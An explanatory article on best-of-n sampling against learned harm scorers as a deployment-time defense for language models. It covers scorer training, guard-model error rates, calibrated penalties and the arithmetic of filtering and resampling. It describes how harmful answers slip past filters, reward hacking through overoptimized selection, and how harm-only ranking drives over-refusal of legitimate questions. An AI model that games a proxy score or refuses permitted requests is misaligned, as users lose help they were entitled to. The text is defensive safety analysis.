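# Best-of-n sampling against a learned harm scorer as a deployment-time defense

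## What the defense is and where it came from

Best-of-n sampling against a learned harm scorer is a way to make a language model safer when it answers, without retraining it. A chatbot's operator has the model write several answers to one prompt and has a second model rate each answer for harm. The operator then sends the user only the answer with the best rating, or only an answer whose rating meets a fixed threshold.

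Researchers classify the method as inference-time alignment, where inference means running a trained model. Its appeal is mostly practical. Retraining is expensive, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may have to repeat it for each new application, user population or change in the safety rules. A selection step sits outside the model, so an operator can add, adjust or remove it without retraining. However, the defense depends on the scorer, which is also a trained model that makes errors, and choosing the best-scoring answer from a large set tends to select answers it has scored wrongly.

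### Sampling an answer and scoring it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. Because each token affects the ones after it, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If one answer happens to open with "Sorry" and another with "Never", the first will probably become a refusal and the second will probably become advice.

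The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so ten runs give ten identical answers and the selector has nothing to choose from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for generating many candidates per prompt.

The second model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual way to build one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book. A developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single score. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until the preferred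 answer tends to score higher. The result is a harm scorer if people judge which answer is less harmful, or a helpfulness scorer if they judge which is more useful.

Liu and colleagues note that comparisons of this kind determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. This hardly matters for ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. It matters more for a fixed cutoff, which works only if a score of 0.3 means roughly the same thing on every prompt.

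### The algorithm, with an example

The model that writes the answers is the base model, and each complete answer is a candidate. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out best-of-n sampling in a few lines:

1. Choose a number n.
2. Draw n candidates from the base model for the same prompt, each independently of the others.
3. Score every candidate.
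4. Find the candidate with the best score.
5. Return it and discard the rest.

No candidate depends on another, so all n can be generated at the same time. The outcome does not change the base model.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and why. The user might be a worried parent or someone with worse intentions. The system generates four candidate responses. The scores below are invented. Harm runs from 0 (harmless) to 1, and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10.

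| Candidate | Content | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the dangerous pairs, then explains how to make the fumes worse | 0.70 | 9.0 |
| 2 | Tells the reader to follow the labels and mix nothing | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Declines to discuss the subject | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Names the dangerous pairs, explains the risk and gives first-aid advice | 0.20 | 8.0 |

If the harm scorer alone determines the selection, best-of-4 returns candidate 3. This avoids the dangerous answer but also discards the good one, so the parent learns nothing. Drawing forty candidates would not help, because the extra draws mostly make an even blander refusal more likely.

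### Four designs

The simplest design ranks the sampled responses by harm score alone. It adds one scorer and a rule for choosing a response, but it is biased toward refusals, as the example shows.

A combined score ranks candidates on helpfulness and harm together. Chittepu and colleagues subtract a weighted harm score from a helpfulness score. With a weight of 5, candidate 4 wins with 7.0 points, ahead of candidate 1 with 5.5. With a weight below 2, the dangerous candidate 1 wins; above about 29, the vague candidate 2 wins; and above about 58, the system refuses again. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, multiply the scores instead. Their agent Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, ranks candidates by a preference score times the average estimated probability that the answer follows each rule in a list.

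A threshold filter checks each candidate against a fixed cutoff instead of comparing candidates with each other, and it releases the first one that passes. If a candidate fails, the system either draws another or returns a fallback, usually a refusal. With a cutoff of 0.30, candidate 1 fails and candidate 2 passes, so the system never draws candidate 4. The user gets a safe but mediocre answer after two draws instead of four. On ordinary prompts the first draw will nearly always pass, so the compute this design uses depends on what users ask.

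Filter-then-rank draws n candidates, drops every one whose learned safety score misses the threshold, and returns the survivor with the highest learned reward, or abstains if none survives. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) define it formally in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In the example, candidate 1 is dropped and candidate 4 has the highest reward of the remaining three. The combined score also selected candidate 4 at a weight of 5. However, a combined score can select a dangerous answer if it is helpful enough, while filter-then-rank rejects that answer however helpful it is, provided the filter catches it.

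All four leave the base model's weights unchanged, a point Lambert stresses for best-of-n. The base model will therefore still write candidate 1 as often as before. Anyone who obtains the weights, or finds a way to reach the model that skips the selection step, gets such answers unfiltered.

### From summaries to harmlessness

Selection with a learned scorer began as a way to get better text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a reward model that scores a summary's general quality. They mainly used it for reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that its outputs score higher. In an appendix, they describe best-of-n as a simple alternative "requiring no training" that samples N summaries at temperature 0.7, scores them,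 and keeps the top one. They tried values of N from 8 to 512 and sent some of the selected summaries back to human labelers to collect data for better reward models.

They also used the procedure to compare scorers. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the selector ranked summaries by ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words, than when it used the reward models. So it was already clear in 2020 that selection can improve quality further with a better scorer.

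A year later, best-of-n moved from an appendix to the main system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. The best version generated 64 answers and released the one a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One explanation the paper offers is that browsing is unpredictable, so making many attempts lets the model visit more pages and lets the scorer judge the results with hindsight. That advantage may not carry over to harm, where candidates usually differ in their wording and how far they comply with the request, rather than in the information they found.

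Researchers began using best-of-n sampling to reduce harm in 2022. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) still ranked up to 64 candidates by helpfulness alone, and more candidates gave better results. In a companion project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) selected for low harm instead, showing human attackers only the two least harmful of sixteen candidates. Sparrow then generated eight candidates per turn, four of them based on web searches, and ranked them by the combined score described above.

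Commercial products have since adopted selection, at least to improve response quality. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query.

The terminology is still inconsistent. Many papers call best-of-n "reranking" or "rejection sampling". *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) warns that "rejection sampling" already names a different procedure in statistics, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces to John von Neumann in 1951. Lambert uses the term for a third procedure, in which a developer trains the model on the winning candidates. Unlike best-of-n, that procedure changes the model's weights, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

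### Errors, and the score behind the score

The defense has to filter out more candidates when the base harm rate is higher. This rate is the probability that a single candidate for a given prompt is harmful. It is close to zero for an ordinary question, such as one about soup, but may be high for a skilful attack, in which case most of the n candidates are harmful.

A threshold filter's miss rate is the share of harmful answers it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it rejects. If the harm scorer had given candidate 1 a score of 0.25, the filter would have accepted it, and filter-then-rank would then have released it as the most helpful of the four. A stricter cutoff lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

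The usual measure of the whole system is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that get a harmful answer. Published figures differ in what they count. Glaese and colleagues asked people to talk Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and it did so in 8% of conversations, whereas the attackers in the Anthropic experiment rated their own success from 0 to 4. Both measures need to be read alongside the rate of over-refusal, which is how often the system refuses or evades requests it could have answered safely. Glaese and colleagues observe that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful.

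A best-of-n system selects on a proxy score, which stands in for the gold score, the true quality or safety of an answer. A running system cannot see the gold score, so researchers build artificial settings in which they can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then select an answer with a proxy and check how the large model scored it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same setup, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold score in the 2022 experiments measures how well an answer follows general instructions, and harm may behave differently.

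Such experiments test for overoptimization, also called reward hacking, in which selecting too strongly for the proxy score lowers the gold score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the candidate with the best harm score may be the one the scorer misjudged most, and a larger n makes such a candidate more likely to appear.

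Researchers quantify the strength of selection with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers the system releases with those the base model would give alone, and it is measured in nats. The divergence is zero with one candidate. Stiennon and colleagues list 1.2 nats for eight candidates and 5.2 for 512, so it grows far more slowly than the number of candidates.

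An operator considering the defense needs to know how much harm selection prevents for a given base harm rate, scorer and n, when drawing more candidates makes the released answer worse, and whether the defense is worth its compute when safety training, which changes the base model itself, is also available. Glaese and colleagues note in their work on Sparrow that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but adds none per answer, while reranking takes a lot of compute for every answer, and that a developer can use both.

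## How the harm scorer is built and weighed against helpfulness

Developers train harm scorers on several kinds of human label. The choice of label affects whether a score can only rank candidates or also has a meaningful cutoff between safe and unsafe.

### Scorers trained on comparisons

A preference model needs only comparisons between pairs of answers. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use it in this form:

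P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of this loss over all the labeled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. The formula uses only score differences, so it doesn't set a boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

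Dai and colleagues added that boundary with a cost model, a scorer for harm alone in which higher numbers are worse. Their annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels together trained the cost model:

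loss = −log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s(A) × c(A)) − log σ(s(B) × c(B))

Here A is the more harmful answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, with a score of zero. The terms make zero a natural cutoff, but they require an extra label for every answer.

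### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, is trained on single texts labeled safe or unsafe rather than on pairs, but someone first has to decide what counts as unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper behind Meta's guard model of that name, lists two prerequisites: a taxonomy of risks and guidelines for what counts as unsafe within each. Companies define these differently and no standard exists, so the paper offers its own sample taxonomy. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma models also assess prompts and answers against defined safety policies.

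Most of these classifiers are language models that read a conversation and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that the probability of harm is computed from the logits, the raw numbers that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If "unsafe" has a logit of 1 and "safe" has a logit of 3, the probability of harm is σ(1 − 3), or 12%. An operator can rank candidates by that probability or compare it with a cutoff.

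### How accurate current classifiers are

Evaluations usually report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, collected published F1 scores for open guard models on six English benchmarks of labeled answers. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran twelve open guards themselves under a single protocol. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the size of each guard's training set. The table combines data from all three, and its last two columns show Lek and colleagues' results on BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers with human safety labels.

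| Guard model | Training examples | Average F1, six benchmarks | BeaverTails: F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 | BeaverTails: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10,500 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | not listed | 68.9 | 69.8 | 89.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | not listed | 70.5 | 67.8 | 89.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86,759 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.19 million | 83.6 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

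The best-known guard models are no longer the best harm scorers. On harmful answers, *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 65.1 for Llama Guard 3, 77.9 for WildGuard, about 81 for Qwen3Guard and 81.6 for its own guard.

Lenin and colleagues' guard, HaloGuard 2.0, matches Qwen3Guard's average of 83.6 with a tenth of the parameters. Over 12,347 test answers, it missed 19.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. It did worst on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, where it missed 30.1% of the harmful answers. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the developers generated part of the training data from an earlier version's mistakes on the same six benchmarks, although they screened out the actual test answers. But some of the apparent errors are not errors. When the developers reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate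 version, they attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to disagreements over policy.

Scores from different evaluations are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3's F1 on the SafeRLHF benchmark is 45.2 in the scores Lenin and colleagues collected and 88.6 in the tests by Lek and colleagues. The two sources agree almost exactly on BeaverTails, so they presumably prepared the SafeRLHF data differently.

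The last column of the table matters more for best-of-n than F1 does. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages over every possible cutoff and so measures whether harmful answers tend to score above harmless ones. On BeaverTails, the smallest ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, has an area of 86.8 but an F1 of only 25.2. More than half of the answers in that benchmark are harmful, so an F1 this low must mean that most of the harmful ones score below 0.5. A filter with that default cutoff would let them through, but a selector that only compares scores could still use the model effectively.

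Even this measure does not quite match the task, because it compares answers to different prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Lenin and colleagues came closer with 332 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The first version of their guard flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%, so its output depended mostly on the prompt. Nearly all the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well in training without using the rest of the answer. This may affect a ranking less than a filter, since a guard can flag both answers and still give the unsafe one a higher score. But a scorer that depends mainly on the prompt gives all n candidates similar scores, and small errors then determine which one is selected.

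Lenin and colleagues reduced the problem by training on another 106,043 answers, in which every safe answer was paired with an unsafe one written for the same prompt. Other guards have the same weakness. Lek and colleagues tested how much the prompt affects a guard's verdict on an answer. WildGuard's verdict changed in about 30% of cases, and their own guard's changed in 6%.

Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can also produce too many tied scores to rank candidates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were zero or one. If three of four candidates score exactly zero, the harm score cannot be used to choose among them. A guard in the same study that outputs only a label had much smoother scores, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. The study tested only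 one reasoning guard, so others may behave better.

### Why ranking by harm alone favors evasive answers

An accurate harm scorer can still be a poor way to choose among responses. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators should rank the first higher for helpfulness and the second higher for harmlessness. Those rankings are right for this prompt, but such labels also train the scorer to favor refusals in general. A refusal almost never carries risk in any of the 14 categories, so it wins or ties nearly every comparison on harm, even against a careful, useful answer to a legitimate question.

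Best-of-n selection magnifies the harm scorer's preference for refusals. Suppose the base model refuses a legitimate but sensitive question 5% of the time, and the scorer rates refusals as the least harmful answers. The selector will then pick a refusal whenever there is at least one among the candidates. With 20 candidates, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 64 candidates, it is 96%. A more accurate harm scorer would not help, because the refusal really is the least harmful candidate.

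The same trade-off between safety and helpfulness appears in methods that apply a safety penalty while the model is still writing. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, ARGS, which scores each possible next token, in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Its answers could be safe, but most were very short and scored badly for helpfulness, because an answer that ends early has less opportunity to break the safety limit.

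One of the three main ways to restore helpfulness is a joint preference model, a single scorer trained on annotators' choices of the better answer overall. This is simple, but each annotator decides how much risk a useful answer may carry, and the operator cannot change that balance later without new labels. Dai and colleagues separated judgments of helpfulness and harm partly because the tension between the two confused annotators.

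An operator who combines two separate scores in a weighted sum can change the balance at any time, but has little basis for choosing the weight because the scores have no common unit. A hard constraint, as in filter-then-rank, needs no weight, but the ranking step can favor harmful answers that the filter missed.

### Setting the weight by calibration

Chittepu and colleagues call their version of the weighted sum Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA. The operator sets a limit on average cost, and a calibration step works out the weight that meets it. Each candidate's score is

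r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

where r is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, c is its learned cost, and λ is the weight. The method starts from a constrained problem: find the distribution of answers with the highest average reward, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the base model, such that the average cost is no higher than a limit τ. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, replaces the constraint with a price λ on each unit of cost. For any given price, the best distribution then has an exact form. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

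The only remaining unknown is λ, which is easy to find because the average cost can only fall as λ rises. Raising λ by a small amount d multiplies the weight of each answer by exp(−dc/β), where c is the answer's cost, so higher-cost answers lose weight relative to lower-cost ones. After rescaling, answers with above-average cost have lost probability and those with below-average cost have gained it. Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost on a prompt falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. Variance is never negative, so the average never rises, and it stays level only if all the answers have the same cost.

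If two equally likely and equally helpful answers have harm scores of 0 and 1, and β is 1, the average harm score is 0.50 when λ is 0, 0.27 when λ is 1, and 0.12 when λ is 2. Because the average falls as λ rises, an operator with a limit of 0.20 could find the right λ by binary search, testing the middle of a range, moving to the upper half if the average is too high and to the lower half if it is not, and repeating. If the average meets the limit without a penalty, λ stays at 0.

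Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. Testing a new value of λ only requires reweighting the existing scores, so the search doesn't need more text from the model. They also repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used a value of λ near the top of the resulting range. This more cautious value is meant for deployments where users ask different things from the calibration prompts. But resampling only reuses prompts already in the set, so it does not protect against a new kind of attack.

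The paper also proves that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. The error bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. With 20 answers per prompt, the bound is uninformative unless β is larger than the largest possible combined score, and with a β that large the method would hardly change the base model's answers. The better evidence that calibration works is therefore experimental. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, Chittepu and colleagues tried a series of limits and measured the average cost of the answers that best-of-20 selected:

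| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

The measured harm score meets every limit that the model can reach, but the weight on harm, λ, rises steeply as the limit tightens. In the table, tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly triples λ, and tightening it further to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten. No weight is high enough to meet a limit of −5.00, because selection can only choose among answers that the base model writes.

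These limits have no absolute meaning. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, a similar model from Alibaba, because the Llama model's answers already had a low average cost and Qwen's did not. They say they trained their cost models with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, which does not tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Satisfying the constraint therefore means that the average cost stayed below a number chosen to suit the model, and an operator would still have to find out what that number means for users.

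### How the calibrated score performed

With best-of-20 sampling on BeaverTails test prompts, both models behaved as the theory predicts. Weights below the calibrated λ exceeded the cost limit, and weights above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

Chittepu and colleagues then compared LARA with other methods, using 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen. They rated the answers with separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. On the Llama prompts, best-of-20 without a penalty gave highly harmful answers. With the calibrated penalty, best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the base model unchanged. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and about as harmless. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made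 the answers less helpful and only marginally safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the base model using a reward model and a cost model, did best overall.

A second evaluation used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 10. Safe RLHF again came first, and best-of-20 scored about level with SafeDPO. But the scores for best-of-20 hardly changed with λ, so by this measure the calibration made almost no difference.

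Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini barely separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Across all methods and weights, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The explanation is plausible, because a judge that gives good answers high marks on both scales would miss a trade-off between them. They conclude that the reward and cost models are the better guide. However, a low correlation shows only that these two models measure different things, not that the cost model measures harm correctly. The two models also come from the same line of research as the scorers that LARA used for selection, and may share their blind spots. Human ratings would help settle the question, but the paper reports none.

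### A limit on the average and a limit on every answer

LARA limits the average cost over all prompts and answers, which can allow rare disasters. If 99 answers each have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, which still meets a limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because that is hard to guarantee for all possible answers with reinforcement learning.

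A single weight also applies equally to every prompt. On a harmless prompt, small, unimportant differences in harm score can steer the selector away from the most helpful answer. A high enough reward can also outweigh the penalty when the prompt is dangerous. Ji and colleagues saw both problems when they added weighted penalties to several selection methods, including best-of-n. Some of these methods had a reasonable average harm score, but all of them released some answers over the limit and were overcautious with answers that were already safe.

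InferenceGuard, an alternative to best-of-n sampling, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a harm score for each token as the model writes. If the budget runs out, the answer receives a very large penalty, however helpful it is. InferenceGuard generates several continuations a block at a time and keeps the most promising ones, instead of waiting for n complete candidates. A small additional network predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within its budget.

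Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this system is "almost surely" safe, meaning that it stays within the budget with probability one. In their argument, going over budget carries an infinite penalty, so any way of answering that has some chance of going over has an infinite average penalty. If the best way of answering has a finite average penalty, it therefore has no chance of going over.

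The proof assumes that the base model can write at least one acceptable answer, that the search finds the best policy, and that token costs are never negative, so later tokens cannot restore budget that earlier ones used. As trained, the cost model of Dai and colleagues violates the last condition because it gives safe answers negative costs, but an operator could set these to zero. A working system also has to use a large finite penalty and a limited search.

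The experiments reflect that gap. On test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, InferenceGuard kept 100% of answers within a budget of 10 when the base model was Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, it kept 91.04% within budget, still the highest rate of any method tested on that model. Ji and colleagues also ran best-of-n with a per-answer budget in place of the weighted penalty. It was among the strongest of the other methods, but it could not use warning signs that appear partway through an answer. They did not test jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

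Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that the learned cost stays within the budget. The reported safety rates have the same limitation, because Ji and colleagues counted an answer as safe if the cost model of Dai and colleagues gave it a cost below 10. If that model gives a dangerous answer a low cost, the system can release it without violating the theorem, and it will count as safe in the experiment. How well the guarantee protects users therefore depends on how often the scorer misses harmful answers. HaloGuard 2.0 is among the most accurate open classifiers, but a filter that blocked every answer it flagged would still release about a fifth of the harmful answers in HaloGuard's own benchmarks.

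## What selection does to the chance of a harmful answer

The chance of releasing a harmful answer depends on the share of harmful answers the filter misses, the base harm rate, how many candidates the system draws, and what it does when they all fail. A filter that misses a fifth of harmful answers will therefore not necessarily release harm a fifth of the time. Drawing more candidates is better for ordinary prompts, but refusing after the first failure can be better for hostile ones.

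### With a perfect scorer

Let p be the base harm rate for a given prompt. Suppose that the system ranks n candidates by harm, and that the scorer always places harmless answers ahead of harmful ones. The system then releases a harmful answer only if all n candidates are harmful. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(harmful answer released) = p^n

| Base harm rate | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
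|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.16% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 6.3% | 0.002% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 66% | 18.5% | 0.12% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

Selection works very well when the base model's answers are usually harmless and poorly when they rarely are. Getting the risk below 1% takes three candidates at a base harm rate of 0.2, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A perfect threshold filter that falls back to a refusal would never release a harmful answer, and p^n, the chance that all n candidates are harmful, would instead be the chance that the user gets a refusal.

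A model may refuse a request on one draw and comply on the next, so the base harm rate can lie anywhere between zero and one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how inconsistent models are by running 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with different temperatures and random seeds.

### With a filter that makes mistakes

Now take a threshold filter with miss rate f and false-alarm rate a. A single draw is harmful and accepted with probability p × f, and harmless and accepted with probability (1 − p) × (1 − a). The harmful share of accepted answers is therefore

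h = pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − a))

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula. If the system releases the first candidate that passes, that candidate is a random accepted answer, whether it was the first draw or the fifteenth. A larger n only lowers the chance that the system runs out of draws and returns the fallback.

A filter with a miss rate (f) of 5% and a false-alarm rate (a) of 10% leaves a harmful share of 1.4% among accepted answers when the base harm rate is 0.2, but the same filter leaves 85% when the base rate is 0.99. Filtering multiplies the odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless answers, by f/(1 − a), which here is 1/18. At a base harm rate of 0.2, there is one harmful answer for every four harmless ones before filtering and one for every 72 afterwards. At 0.99, the odds fall from 99:1 to 5.5:1, so most accepted answers are still harmful. To reduce the harmful share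 to 1% on the second prompt, the filter could miss only about one harmful answer in 11,000.

Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" to mean the harmful answers that pass a filter, and they prove a limit on it that needs only the scorer's average error. Suppose the safety score runs from 0 to 1, a harmful answer should get 0, and the cutoff is b. A harmful answer that passes scores at least b, so the scorer's squared error on it is at least b². If the average squared error over all the base model's answers is ε², harmful answers that pass can make up at most ε²/b² of those answers. Dividing by the share of answers that pass gives the limit on h.

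In the two examples above, 73% and 5.9% of candidates pass. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a typical error ε of 0.2, the upper limit on the harmful share is 22% for the first prompt. For the second, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A low average error therefore provides little protection on prompts where the filter rejects nearly all candidates.

### Refusing once or drawing again

When a candidate fails, the operator can return the fallback immediately or draw another candidate. If the filter accepts a single draw with probability s, the chance that it accepts at least one of up to n draws is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Multiplying this by h gives the chance of releasing a harmful answer. The table uses the same filter as before.

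| Base harm rate | Maximum draws | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.0% | 72.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.20 | 16 | 1.4% | 98.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 86.5% |
| 0.90 | 16 | 30.1% | 60.1% | 9.8% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.9% | 94.2% |
| 0.99 | 16 | 52.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |

For the first prompt, resampling is clearly worthwhile because it nearly eliminates needless refusals and adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of harm. For the last prompt, it raises the chance of harm from 5% to 52%, because each new draft gives the filter another chance to miss a harmful one. Resampling can push the risk above the filter's miss rate, whereas refusing after one failure keeps it at p × f, which can't exceed the miss rate however hostile the prompt is.

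Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in code. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each task in a standard programming benchmark and accepted the first that passed the benchmark's tests. They then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Resampling could not reduce the share of wrong programs among those that passed, so this share limited accuracy even with unlimited computing power.

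They also assigned a penalty to each wrong program. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the calculation ignored the compute used by each attempt. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. The argument also applies to harmful answers, but the exact numbers do not, because these were coding tasks with a filter that never rejected correct programs.

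For a single prompt with a known base harm rate, the formula gives no intermediate number of draws as the optimum. If the fallback is worth nothing, every accepted answer has the same expected value, so the operator should either keep drawing or never release anything. Suppose a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a harmless one is good. Resampling is then worthwhile at a base harm rate of 0.2, where the filter accepts 72 harmless answers for each harmful one, but not at 0.9, where it accepts only two.

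Stroebl and colleagues found a small optimal number of attempts because their tasks varied in difficulty. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. Repeated rejections should similarly increase the share of hostile prompts among those that remain. Suppose that 1% of prompts are hostile, with a base harm rate of 0.99, and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The chance that a prompt is hostile is 8% after one rejection by the filter above, 43% after two, and 87% after three. An operator could therefore allow one or two more draws after the first rejection and then refuse. This would correct most false alarms on ordinary prompts while giving a hostile prompt few chances to get a harmful answer past the filter. It would still refuse some harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, because their answers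 would also be rejected repeatedly.

### What changes when errors are shared

These calculations assume that each draw has the same chance of being harmful, and that the filter has the same chance of missing each harmful answer. This is reasonable for one fixed prompt, because the system samples every candidate separately from the same model. But published error rates are averages over many prompts. If p and f differ between prompts, putting their averages into the formulas gives the wrong result.

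With a perfect scorer, estimating the benefit of selection from the average harm rate overstates it when rates vary across prompts. Suppose a fifth of prompts have a base harm rate of 0.9 and the rest have a rate of 0.025, for an average of 0.2. Best-of-4 then releases a harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 0.16% if every prompt had a rate of 0.2. If a fifth of prompts always produce harmful answers and the rest never do, selection has no effect on the chance of a harmful answer.

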